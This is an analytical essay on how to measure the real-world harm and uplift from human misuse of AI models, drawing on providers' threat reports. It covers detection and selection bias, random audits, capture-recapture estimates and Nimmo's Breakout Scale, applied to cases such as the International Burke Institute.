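# Measuring real-world uplift from AI misuse beyond counts of detected operations

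## What threat reports count and what uplift means

A threat report describes malicious activity that a company has found and disrupted on its own service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Threat Intelligence Group publish reports on people who use AI models to write malware, run scams, monitor dissidents or spread propaganda. Researchers treat these reports as evidence about real-world misuse. For example, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) cites OpenAI and Google to support its statement that attackers already use language models, to some extent, for phishing and for research on their victims.

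Some reports also give a number. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. One news outlet repeated the figure in *‘Evolution, not revolution’*, a story with "growing misuse of AI" in its headline.

The growth in OpenAI's running total of disrupted networks does not show that misuse is increasing, because a running total can only rise and this one would have grown even if misuse had halved. The total includes networks that broke OpenAI's usage policies and that the company found and reported, whether or not they had victims. The October cases include scam centres in Cambodia and Myanmar, a Russian-speaking malware developer and a set of fake accounts posting about the South China Sea. A higher total next year could result from more misuse or from more investigators. This is a problem of detection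 bias, the distortion that arises because detected operations differ from undetected ones. Announcing *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI concluded from their own cases that malicious users "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain novel offensive capability.

### What a case entry contains

Much of this reporting concerns influence operations. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) defines an influence operation as an effort to sway public debate or decisions that relies at least partly on covert activity. Ben Nimmo was then an outside researcher and later co-wrote OpenAI's reports. Under his definition, an operation can use true material. He counts Russian military intelligence's 2016 leak of real emails from the Democratic National Committee because the leakers hid behind an invented activist. Anthropic's definition is a little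 wider. It requires an intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence, and a hidden sponsor is typical but not necessary. The two companies may therefore be counting slightly different things.

OpenAI has published threat reports every few months. The June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covered ten cases, and further collections followed in October 2025 and February 2026. Later in 2026 it also issued shorter reports on one or two operations each, such as *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025, then followed with a long one, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), on activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that the cases in that report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones.

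Each case entry in OpenAI's October 2025 report has four headings: Actor, Behavior, Completions and Impact. The entry on "Stop News", a Russian operation that OpenAI had first described a year earlier, is a fair example. Under Actor, the investigators trace the accounts to Russia and judge the activity consistent with a marketing company. Behavior describes how the operators used the model, mostly to write material for social media and for websites that imitated news outlets, but also to turn long Russian texts into French video scripts. Completions describes the output, which consisted of French articles praising Russia's role in Africa, English articles attacking Ukraine, and advertisements for unlicensed gambling. Impact gives audience figures. The main X account had 172 followers, none of its posts had more than four retweets, and a YouTube channel listed about 255,000 views across 50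 videos.

The last heading covers different things in different entries. For the influence operations, it introduces audience figures, which bear on what the operation achieved. For the cyber cases, OpenAI used it to record that it had closed the accounts and had found no evidence of the model giving the attackers capabilities they could not have got elsewhere. The finding about capabilities bears on what AI added, but the account closures are OpenAI's own response and don't measure the operation's results or AI's contribution to them.

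*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) departs from OpenAI's earlier layout by using separate headings for AI activity and non-AI activity. It covers a sham think tank called the International Burke Institute, whose operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute's website. The website itself relied little on ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. Under the older headings, a reader could easily have mistaken the whole institute for a product of AI.

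### From content to harm

Several steps separate a model's output from any harm, and an operation can fail at any of them. An operator produces content and posts it. Real people see it, and some of them read it through, reply to it or pass it on. Some of those people change their opinion, some of them then behave differently, and the new behaviour hurts someone.

Many fail early. Anthropic describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and ran more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them. The first two links, production and posting, were impressive. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement from real readers. (Anthropic also cut the operation off early, so nobody knows what audience it might have found.)

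Other operations get much further and still do little damage. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts from St Petersburg, organised two opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston and invited one side to bring firearms. People turned up, which puts the operation at the sixth link, changed behaviour. But fewer than a dozen came on one side and about 60 on the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo writes that he first considered the episode a success but later doubted it, because no outsider knows what the organisers wanted.

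The links need not follow in strict order, either. The leaked Democratic emails led the party's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, to resign. Her resignation required journalists' attention and a decision by a few officials, but it didn't depend on any voters changing their minds.

Three kinds of observer watch this chain, and each has a view of only part of it.

| Link | Model provider | Social media platform | Outside researcher |
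|---|---|---|---|
| Content produced | Yes, on its own model | No | Rarely, through leaks |
| Content posted | Only by searching public sites for matching text | Yes, on its own service | Public posts, on any service |
| Real people exposed | No | Views, and signs of which accounts are fake | Public view counts |
| Attention | No | Reactions, shares, comments | Public reactions and press coverage |
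| Changed opinion | No | Hints in comments | Surveys and experiments |
| Changed behaviour | No | Only behaviour on the platform | Events, turnout, official records |
| Harm | Rarely | Rarely | Victims, courts, news reports |

Model providers have the earliest view of an operation. Anthropic points out that it may see an operation being built, while a social media site usually finds it once its content is circulating. Anthropic's own visibility "ends once it's live", and its investigators then depend on public sources and on what other companies share. They can sometimes still trace the output, and in one case they matched a text written by Claude to a post with roughly 2,000 views on a Telegram channel tied to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A provider's view of production also has gaps, because operators mix tools. The February 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*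 notes that one operator may use different AI models at different points in the work.

Providers also see what operators write about themselves. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts that OpenAI banned that October mostly used the model to write progress reports for their superiors. In such reports, operators name targets and claim successes that an investigator can check, and OpenAI did check them. The reports are poor evidence on their own because, as Wanless (2020) observes in *On Disinformation*, the people behind a campaign have an obvious interest in claiming that it worked.

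Wanless is nearly as wary of the platforms, whose figures for reach and engagement do not directly measure any effect on the audience. In her words, "Evidence of activity is not the same as proof of effect." To show an effect, an analyst needs a baseline, a reason to connect the action with a particular change, and a way to track that change in the audience. Outside researchers are best placed to supply these through surveys and experiments, but Nimmo notes that they usually discover an operation when it is well under way, and that comments come only from people who chose to comment. Many other influences also act on large political subjects at the same time.

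It is hard to tell what AI contributed to an operation. The provider can see what its model did but almost nothing of any harm that followed. Researchers who can study that harm seldom know which posts came from a model, or what the operators would have written without one.

### Impact and uplift

Impact is what an operation changed in the world, whatever tools it used. Uplift is the difference between the harm an actor did with AI and the harm the same actor would have done without it. Nobody can observe the harm without AI, because it is a counterfactual, so analysts have to estimate it from something comparable, such as the same group's work before it adopted AI.

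An operation can have a large impact even if AI gave it no uplift. Suppose an intelligence service forges a letter from a finance minister without using AI, and the minister resigns after a newspaper prints it. An officer then asks a chatbot to tidy up his report to headquarters. The chatbot's maker finds the report, bans the account and publishes the case. The minister would have resigned even if the officer had never used the chatbot.

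The Russian operation with the progress reports is somewhat like this. In *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, Johnson (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it and an Iranian operation at 4 and 5 out of 6, the first operations it had considered high-impact. Yet the Russian accounts used ChatGPT mostly for internal paperwork. ChatGPT may still have provided some uplift, since OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also covers the creation of fakes, but the rating alone doesn't show how much.

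AI can also greatly increase what an actor produces without increasing harm. Suppose a man who used to write 50 political posts a week by hand now has a model write 10,000, in six languages. A platform's spam filter hides all of them, and his handwritten posts did no harm either, so AI has multiplied his output by 200 but added no harm. People who speak of large uplift with no impact mean uplift at the first link of the chain, in what the actor is able to produce. That gain is real and may matter later if he learns to get past the filter. But it is different from uplift in harm, so a claim about uplift is hard to interpret unless its author specifies which link it refers to.

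Published uses of "uplift" differ on whether it means greater ability or more attempted attacks. AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a model becomes too dangerous to release without further safeguards, generally mean ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a framework with a threshold of "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools, and criticises it for not defining how much is material. The usual test is an uplift study, a controlled trial that compares people with and without access to the model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "volume uplift" as the number of actors multiplied by attempts per actor with AI, divided by the same product without it. If AI doubled the number of attackers and each made three times as many attempts, volume uplift would be six, regardless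 of how many attacks failed.

Anthropic's September 2026 definition ties uplift most closely to harm. Its section on cyber operations describes uplift as the boost AI gives to an actor's capability, and equates this with the extra harm done with AI compared with without it. The company considers how AI changed the actor's speed, scale and depth. An example of speed is a group that went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. For scale, Anthropic points to individual operators who handled dozens of victims in parallel. Depth is less distinct, and seems to concern how far into unfamiliar systems an attacker can work, and with how much specialist knowledge.

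The wording treats a boost in capability and an increase in harm as the same thing, but the man with the spam-filtered posts shows that one can occur without the other. Anthropic draws a similar distinction elsewhere in the same volume, where it calls autonomy and harm "separate axes" and notes that several of the most serious break-ins it describes came from operations in which a human directed every step. For influence operations, the company uses Nimmo's Breakout Scale, which sorts operations into six categories by how far they spread. That grade applies to the operation as a whole and doesn't measure how much AI contributed. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, accordingly lists assessing uplift among the aims of a new framework.

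OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) summarizes its findings as "no significant audience increase due to our services". This is a claim about uplift at the third link of the chain, because it compares the operators' audiences with what they would have been without OpenAI's services. Before accepting it, a reader would want to know how large the audiences were before the operators started using AI.

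### The order of the questions

An analyst reading a threat report needs to answer several questions, and taking them in order saves work. The first is about the sample: which operations the company could detect, which of those it chose to publish, and what the analyst can infer from them about the rest. The second is about spread, meaning whether the content left the place where the operators planted it. The third is about reach, the number of real people who saw the content, excluding fake accounts and repeat views. The fourth is about effect, meaning whether exposure changed what those people thought, talked about or did.

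The analyst estimates AI's contribution last because it is a share of the operation's total effect, and some estimate of that total is needed first. If an operation has ended and no real person saw its content, the analyst can put its uplift in harm at zero without working out what the model did.

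## Working out what a sample of detected operations can show

An operation appears in a company's threat report only if its operators used that company's model and the company noticed them, investigated the case and decided to publish it. The chances multiply, so the published share can be very small. As an invented example, if 40% of all operations used a given model, and the company noticed 30% of those, investigated half of what it noticed and published a quarter of what it investigated, 1,000 operations would yield 15 published cases. Outsiders don't know the real percentages. A company can work out what share of its investigations it publishes, but it can't learn from its own records how many operators use something else.

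### How operations drop out

No provider can see what operators do with a model they run on their own machines. They can do this with an open-weight model, one whose developer releases the trained parameters for anybody to download. CopyCop, a Russian network that imitates news outlets, hosts its own uncensored models based on Meta's Llama 3, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*. The security company's full report, Recorded Future (2025), names two likely versions, both built on the small eight-billion-parameter Llama. Meta doesn't see what CopyCop types into these models.

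Some operators use a provider's model for only a small part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. Later that month the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report, and OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere, and experiments with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm all of this, though it found hashtags and fake accounts that matched some of the claims. If the user had written those reports unaided, OpenAI would have learned far less.

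In June 2026 OpenAI described two more groups, both probably in China, that did write their posts with ChatGPT. OpenAI could not determine why they chose an American model over a Chinese one, so an analyst can't assume that these groups resemble operators who use Chinese models.

The operations a company detects depend partly on where its investigators are already looking. Of the nine influence cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, seven came from the company's own detection systems and investigations and two from outside tips. Anthropic found the French agency with 70 fake news sites, for instance, through investigations already under way in the region. A region that nobody is investigating will produce fewer cases even if it has as many operations.

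Anthropic's warning that its cases "aren't typical misuse" concerns the last filter, publication. Companies can also withhold material for reasons unrelated to its importance. In a Carnegie Endowment guide for investigators by Jackson, Smith and colleagues, the analyst Jacob Wallis recalls working on a Chinese campaign that Twitter exposed in June 2020. Twitter released data on 23,750 accounts but withheld another 150,000 that the operators had hacked or stolen, to protect the real users' privacy. The public data therefore covered about one in seven of the accounts Twitter had identified.

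Even the number of published cases depends on how a company separates one operation from another. One of Anthropic's nine influence cases combines the work of three Iranian institutions, and another combines four separate Russian state-media operations. Counting each of these institutions and operations separately would give fourteen cases instead of nine.

### When the count changes but the number of operations does not

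If 100 operations take place each year and a company detects 20% of them in the first year and 40% in the second, perhaps because it hired more investigators, it will report 20 cases and then 40. A newspaper could accurately write that detected operations had doubled, and most readers would take this to mean that misuse had doubled. If the true number had fallen to 60 in the second year, the company would still have reported 24 cases, 20% more than in the first.

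Detection probably improves over time. Anthropic feeds the findings of each investigation back into its detection systems, so finding one operation makes similar ones easier to find. Writers sometimes account for this when reporting rising counts. The European Union's diplomatic service logged 750 cases of foreign information manipulation in the year to November 2023, nearly double the previous year's figure. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) cites the service and describes the change as a rise in detected incidents.

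Child protection is a more extreme example. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in the United States, received fewer than 5,000 AI-related reports in 2023 and about 67,000 in 2024, according to TechStory. In 2025 it received more than 1.5 million. But NCMEC's *The work never stops* attributes 1.1 million of those to Amazon's AI services and says they contained no actionable information. Amazon had been scanning its models' training data and reporting matches with known abuse images. It stated that none of the material it reported was AI-generated, according to a post at Stanford CIS, an internet policy centre. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the company also told reporters that it had set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little. Excluding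 Amazon's reports leaves roughly 400,000, about six times the 2024 figure. Some of that increase may be real, but the total alone can't show how much.

Counts can also fall because fewer people are looking. In *The GoLaxy Revelations* (2025), a podcast by Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, Renée DiResta said that her former group at Stanford, which tracked influence operations, used to pool evidence with social media platforms to identify foreign networks. She said that this cooperation has ended and that some platforms have cut the teams that did the work. *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), a New York Times article, reports that the Trump administration also dismantled the teams at three US agencies that warned the public about foreign influence campaigns. A drop in published operations after 2025 would therefore be unsurprising even if the true number had grown.

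A raw count of AI incidents mixes together how readily people report incidents, how widely people use AI, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating harm and use separately. It treats trends as more reliable than levels, because a constant bias largely cancels out when an analyst compares one year with the next, but this doesn't hold if the detection rate has changed. The paper also shows that the number of entries can be a poor measure of harm, because one entry can stand for a single person or for thousands. For a question about chatbots and self-harm, a public incident database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the harm those entries described went from 2 instances to between 10,014 and 110,025.

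A count does establish a minimum. If a company has correctly identified 40 operations, there were at least 40.

### Why the bias runs both ways

Careless operators are easier to catch, which makes AI misuse look weaker than it is. The Iranian operators in Anthropic's report used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location but repeatedly told Claude their institution and job. OpenAI traced a romance scam to Cambodia partly because individual workers identified themselves, including one who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Operators who keep such details out of their prompts are less likely to be in the sample and may also be better at the rest of the operation.

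Providers do catch some skilled groups. Anthropic, for example, disrupted an espionage operation that it links to Midnight Blizzard, one of the best-known Russian state hacking groups. But nobody knows how many equally skilled groups it missed.

Early disruption also makes misuse look weak, because it hides what an operation would have gone on to do. Statisticians call an outcome censored when observation stops before the outcome could appear. If a patient in a drug trial moves abroad after two months, the researchers know that he survived for at least two months, and they would be wrong to record him as having died then. Bans censor data about operations in the same way. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance platform, apparently for a commercial vendor called S2T. The project was at the pilot stage and had more than 255 fake accounts, which it seems not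 to have used. Anthropic found no sign that anyone had carried out the later stages of S2T's surveillance, such as breaking into people's devices, against real targets. That is a good result for the ban, but it can't be used to estimate how many people the finished product would have harmed.

An analyst can still learn something from censored cases by considering how long each one ran. An audience of 200 could be promising after three days but is a failure after a year. The French agency's network is somewhere in between. Its sites were already publishing near-identical articles on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least eleven weeks in public and thousands of articles with which to find readers. Its poor results are therefore better evidence of weakness than Anthropic's description of the disruption as "early" suggests,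 although some websites take longer than eleven weeks to find an audience.

When platforms remove accounts, they also remove evidence of what an operation achieved. OpenAI found that posts from the campaign against Takaichi had almost no engagement, and the most-viewed meme it located on one art-sharing site had 108 views. However, the ChatGPT user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. OpenAI therefore called its evidence "likely incomplete". The posts its investigators found still online may have survived because so few people had seen them.

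Selecting notable cases has the opposite effect and makes misuse look worse. Journalists then pick the most striking cases from Anthropic's selection, and readers who see only those will overestimate how serious the average case is. But a case can be notable for reasons other than its impact. OpenAI published its two Chinese cases in June 2026 because of what they revealed about the operators' intentions, and it found no evidence that either operation had spread beyond its own accounts. Before correcting for this bias, an analyst needs to know why the company thought the case was worth publishing.

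Nobody has measured how large any of these biases is, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### The missing comparison group

A model provider's sample contains only operations that used AI. Measuring uplift requires comparing these with operations that did not use AI, which would be missing from the sample even if the provider caught every malicious user on its service and published every case.

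Suppose a report describes 20 operations that used AI, of which 2 reached a large audience, a success rate of 10%. If operations without AI succeed 2% of the time, AI may be helping. If they also succeed 10% of the time, there is no sign that it helps. If they succeed 20% of the time, the AI users are doing worse, perhaps because weaker groups adopted it first. The report is equally consistent with all three cases because it doesn't include the success rate without AI. A larger sample of AI operations wouldn't supply that rate, and Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts also lacks it. Even knowing the rate wouldn't be enough, since groups that adopt AI may differ from the others in money, skill or choice of target.

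Comparisons within the sample can still answer other questions. In one Russian case, OpenAI saw a user generate seven tweets from a single prompt and found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827. Since the same model wrote both tweets in one batch, the use of AI can't explain the gap, and OpenAI reasonably concluded that follower counts mattered more. But the comparison doesn't show how a tweet written by a person would have performed on the large account.

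After ChatGPT refused to help the operators in the Takaichi case, they carried on without it. This is a poor natural experiment, because it compares ChatGPT with whatever else the operators had available, which included other AI. At least one of the accounts that posted the campaign's hashtag had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI doesn't think they came from its own tools.

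### Denominators and random audits

The easiest remedy is for companies to report their denominators, meaning how many accounts they screened, how many they investigated, and how many cases they confirmed but didn't publish. Suppose a company confirmed 20 cases from 200 investigations in one year and 40 from 400 in the next. It confirmed 10% both times, so the most likely explanation for the increase is that it searched twice as hard. But the figures would be the same if misuse had doubled and the company had hired enough staff to keep up. Denominators rule out some explanations but can still leave several, and they don't cover operations that the company never flagged.

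A random audit can find some of the operations that detectors miss. The company picks accounts at random, whether or not its detectors flagged them, and has people review them. Because the sample is random, the share of malicious accounts in it is an unbiased estimate of the share on the whole service, if the reviewers judge correctly.

Malicious accounts are rare, so a random sample may contain few or none. If 100 accounts in a million belong to influence operations, a random sample of 10,000 will contain one on average, and there is a 37% chance that it contains none. After finding none, the company could say with 95% confidence only that there were fewer than about 300 in the million. It can get a better estimate by sampling more heavily from the accounts most likely to be malicious. If 20,000 of the accounts produce a lot of political content and include 80 of the 100 malicious ones,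 a sample of 5,000 from that group would contain about 20. The company then weights the results by how heavily it sampled each group. The estimate for the remaining 980,000 accounts is still imprecise, because if the company takes its other 5,000 from there, each malicious account it finds counts as 196.

Reviewers may also fail to recognise an operation in their sample. OpenAI investigated a small group of accounts, probably in China, that drafted emails inviting American officials to paid consultations. It suspected recruitment by a foreign intelligence service, but some of the requests were for what looked like ordinary hiring messages or help installing software. A reviewer who saw one of these conversations in a random sample might well judge it harmless. An audit also requires staff to read the conversations of people nobody suspects, and it can't cover operators who use another company's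 model or their own.

### Leaks and outside tips

Another approach is to start from operations that came to light without a detection system. One example comes from GoLaxy, a Chinese company founded by the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences. An employee angry about pay and working conditions apparently leaked 399 pages of its internal papers, which Goldstein and Benson have put online in *The GoLaxy Documents*. Because the leak didn't depend on anyone's prompts, the case avoids the bias towards operators who are careless with a chatbot.

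The papers are informative about GoLaxy's ambitions and methods. The company describes its Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, as collecting social media data, building profiles of individuals and producing messages to suit them. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), GoLaxy claims to have filtered 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users down to about 3,000 key actors. The New York Times reports that the company also claims to hold profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress.

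There is little evidence about results. The New York Times could not tell from the papers how well the campaigns had worked, or whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. One campaign used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise for China's pandemic policy and seems to have made little difference. Some of the papers are sales presentations, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they are a poor guide to what the company can do with current models. GoLaxy denies building a bot network or working on elections, and calls the newspaper's information about it "misinformation". Brett Benson, one of the two researchers who revealed the papers, said on the podcast that the claims of success in Hong Kong come from the papers and that nobody has analysed them objectively.

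Leaks are also a biased sample. An operation is more likely to leak if it has enough staff that one of them may be unhappy, and enough documents to be worth taking. Leaks therefore overrepresent companies with clients relative to people working alone.

Leaks are probably most useful as a test of detection. An analyst can list the operations that became known through leaks and count how many of them the providers also found. S2T would be on the list. In February 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described one of S2T's surveillance products, using a brochure in leaked Colombian military files, and the account that Anthropic banned three years later behaved much as the brochure described. GoLaxy is a less fair test of American providers because its public platform has used DeepSeek, so those providers may never have had anything to detect.

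Outside tips can serve the same purpose. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan operator who ordered tweets in batches of 50. Among the influence cases it graded, Anthropic gave the radio operation the highest impact rating and the Kenyan one the lowest, so tips don't lead only to high-impact operations. Two tips are far too few to estimate a detection rate. If a company received tips about 30 operations and had already found 12 of them itself, an analyst could estimate its detection rate at 40%, at least for the kind of operation that outsiders come across.

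### Capture-recapture

That calculation is most of a method biologists use to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of the fish in the lake.

For influence operations, two lists from different organisations replace the two catches. Say a model provider has found 40 operations and a social media platform has found 30, with 12 on both lists. The platform's list suggests that the provider finds 12 out of every 30 operations. If its 40 cases are 40% of the total, the total is 100. In general, the estimate is the size of the first list times the size of the second, divided by the overlap:

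40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two organisations have seen 58 different operations between them (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves an estimated 42 that neither has seen. The margin of error is wide because there are so few cases. Douglas Chapman's standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total from 100 to 97, with a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 129.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to be on the other. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that dependence between lists is the method's known failure. Lists in threat reporting are plainly dependent. A tip from OpenAI put the Kenyan operator on Anthropic's list, a lead from Meta started one of OpenAI's Russian investigations, and Anthropic shares technical indicators with other companies after most of its cases.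 If shared tips raise the overlap from 12 to 24, the estimate falls to 50.

| Situation | On both lists | Seen by either | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies fail to match a third of the shared cases | 8 | 62 | 150 | 88 |
| Independent lists, correctly matched | 12 | 58 | 100 | 42 |
| Shared tips double the overlap | 24 | 46 | 50 | 4 |

With an overlap of 24, the two organisations appear to have found nearly everything. The margin of error also shrinks, to about five either way, so the worse estimate looks more precise. The opposite mistake can happen when companies don't notice that they are describing the same operation. Researchers know one long-running Chinese network as both Spamouflage and Dragonbridge, and an analyst who treated them as two networks would undercount the overlap and overestimate the total.

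Even lists compiled in isolation can give a misleading total if some operations are easier to catch than others. Suppose there are 50 careless operations and 50 careful ones, and two organisations each catch 60% of the careless and 10% of the careful. Each list has 35 cases. About 18 or 19 appear on both, nearly all of them careless, and the formula gives a total of about 66 instead of 100. The estimate also leaves out operations that neither organisation could ever detect.

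Companies could reduce the problem by recording how and when they first learned of each case, so that an analyst could set aside cases that began with a tip from the other list, though nobody would know which of those the company would eventually have found on its own. A third list also helps, because statisticians can then model the dependence between each pair of lists. They still have to make an assumption about how all three interact, and as Theodoro points out, the data can't test it. The sensible way to use capture-recapture here is to publish a range of estimates under different assumptions about shared tips.

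No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have estimated the number of undetected influence operations by this method or any other. The figures in circulation come from interested parties and refer to accounts, not operations. DiResta mentioned a Russian contractor that boasted in leaked documents that only 1% of its accounts get caught. X's head of product has alleged that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on the platform, a figure that the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* repeats without endorsing. Benson said that researchers don't yet know whether the number of cases is small or large, and will have to measure detection before they can measure influence. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, which is probably the right approach to undetected influence operations at present.

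## Grading how far an operation spread

Once an operation is discovered, investigators next need to find out whether its content spread beyond where the operators posted it. OpenAI and Anthropic both grade this with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo designed in 2020 for investigating operations that are still running.

### Why Nimmo measured spread

The obvious way to judge an influence operation is to measure whether it changed anyone's opinion, traditionally by polling the target audience before, during and after the campaign. Armies take this seriously for their own operations, and the US Army's manual on the subject devotes nine pages to assessing impact.

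Nimmo concluded that outside investigators can't measure how an operation changes people's opinions while it is under way. They usually find it late, so they have no earlier poll to compare with, and they don't know which opinions the operators hoped to change. He didn't think view counts were an adequate substitute. News outlets reported that as many as 126 million Americans could have seen the Internet Research Agency's posts on Facebook, but the figure left out Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, and he thought it confirmed only that the operation was big.

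His solution tracks where content spreads, because content has to reach a community before it can change what people there believe. Investigators can't see beliefs, but they can often see a post move from one group to another, and a second investigator can check the same evidence. The scale therefore measures potential impact, since an operation may reach five communities without changing anyone's mind, or harden opinions in its first community without ever leaving it.

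### How to assign a grade

The analyst starts by finding the insertion points, the communities or platforms where the operators themselves planted content. Nimmo prefers this term to "target audience" because an outsider can see where a post appeared but can't reliably tell whom the operators wanted to reach. An insertion point can be a single person, as in Distinguished Impersonator, where Iranian operators posed as journalists and asked real people for interviews. An operation can also try several insertion points in turn. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that leaked trade documents before the 2019 British election, started on Reddit, then tagged politicians and journalists on Twitter, and finally emailed activists directly. None of these moves was a breakout, because the operators spread the content themselves each time.

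A breakout happens when people outside the operation carry its content to a new audience. If a genuine Black Lives Matter activist retweets a meme from the Internet Research Agency, that is a breakout within Twitter. If somebody posts a screenshot of one of the agency's tweets on a platform where it has no accounts, that is a breakout to another platform. High traffic alone doesn't make a breakout. In 2017 a Saudi royal adviser, Saud al-Qahtani, promoted hashtags attacking Qatar that got heavy traffic on Twitter, but judging by their profiles, most of the people who shared them already supported the Saudi government.

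Hostile attention also counts as a breakout. After a terrorist attack in London in March 2017, some of Britain's biggest tabloids featured an anti-Muslim tweet from a fake American account run by the agency. Much of the coverage was critical, but it brought the account a very large new audience.

With the insertion points and breakouts listed, the analyst assigns the category.

| Category | Condition | Example from the 2020 paper |
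|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A network posted 15,000 tweets in a few minutes accusing Polish protesters of faking their support. Traffic fell to zero within a couple of hours. |
| Two | One platform with a breakout, or several platforms without one | The Chinese network Spamouflage posted on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but all the reactions came from its own accounts. |
| Three | Several platforms, several breakouts | "Pizzagate", a false story about a Washington pizzeria, spread from fringe forums to several social media platforms before the mainstream press reported it. |
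| Four | Mainstream media carry the content | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations from an Iranian operation's fake website. |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats the message | The musician Roger Waters called the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, fake. The Russian and Syrian governments had been spreading that claim. |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russian military intelligence leaked the Democratic National Committee's emails, and the party's chair resigned. |

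An operation can skip categories, as the Iranian website did when it reached Reuters without first becoming popular on several platforms. Category Three is usually brief, because a story that spreads by itself on several platforms tends to attract technology reporters, whose articles move it to Category Four.

The last step is to record the date a grade applies to. For Nimmo, a category describes an operation at one moment, and an operation can move down the scale as well as up. In September 2014 the Internet Research Agency was active on several platforms with little genuine spread. By late 2016 it had reached the top of the scale, and by October 2019 it was active almost entirely on Instagram, with limited breakout. An analyst who gives the agency a single grade should specify whether that grade is its highest or its latest.

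### The International Burke Institute

On 25 August 2026, OpenAI placed the International Burke Institute, a sham think tank that ChatGPT users in Russia had promoted on social media, at "the lower end of Category Three". The institute claims to be based in Israel. Its main product, the Burke Sovereignty Index, ranks nearly 200 countries in seven areas, including economics, the military and "cognitive sovereignty". Josef Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, reports that Russia comes fourth, behind the United States, China and Switzerland.

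The operation had many insertion points. OpenAI traced its posts to X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others from accounts that looked like ordinary users' but did little except post its articles. On Substack, the institute's account replied to real users and asked them to follow it. One operator made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye. Some of these channels shared the institute's posts.

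Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes activity on Instagram as well, where the operators posted videos of AI-generated analysts and journalists speaking to the camera. They spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram ads. They also uploaded fabricated research papers by fictitious authors to genuine academic hosting sites. A paper introducing the index, *The Sovereignty Gap* (2026), appeared on a political science preprint site in May, though it isn't clear whether this is one of the papers Meta meant. Preprint sites publish papers before peer review, so an upload there counts as another insertion point but doesn't show that any academic took the index seriously.

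Activity on this many platforms is enough for Category Two. Category Three also requires breakouts on more than one of them, and there is little published evidence of any. OpenAI found that typical posts had few views and the official accounts few subscribers. Meta counted about 200 followers for the operation's Facebook pages and about 200 for its Instagram accounts. The Telegram channels had the most followers, generally 10,000 to 20,000 each. But OpenAI describes these as the operation's own channels, so their followers are an audience at an insertion point, even if they are all real people. A breakout would occur if, for example, a follower forwarded a post to an unconnected group.

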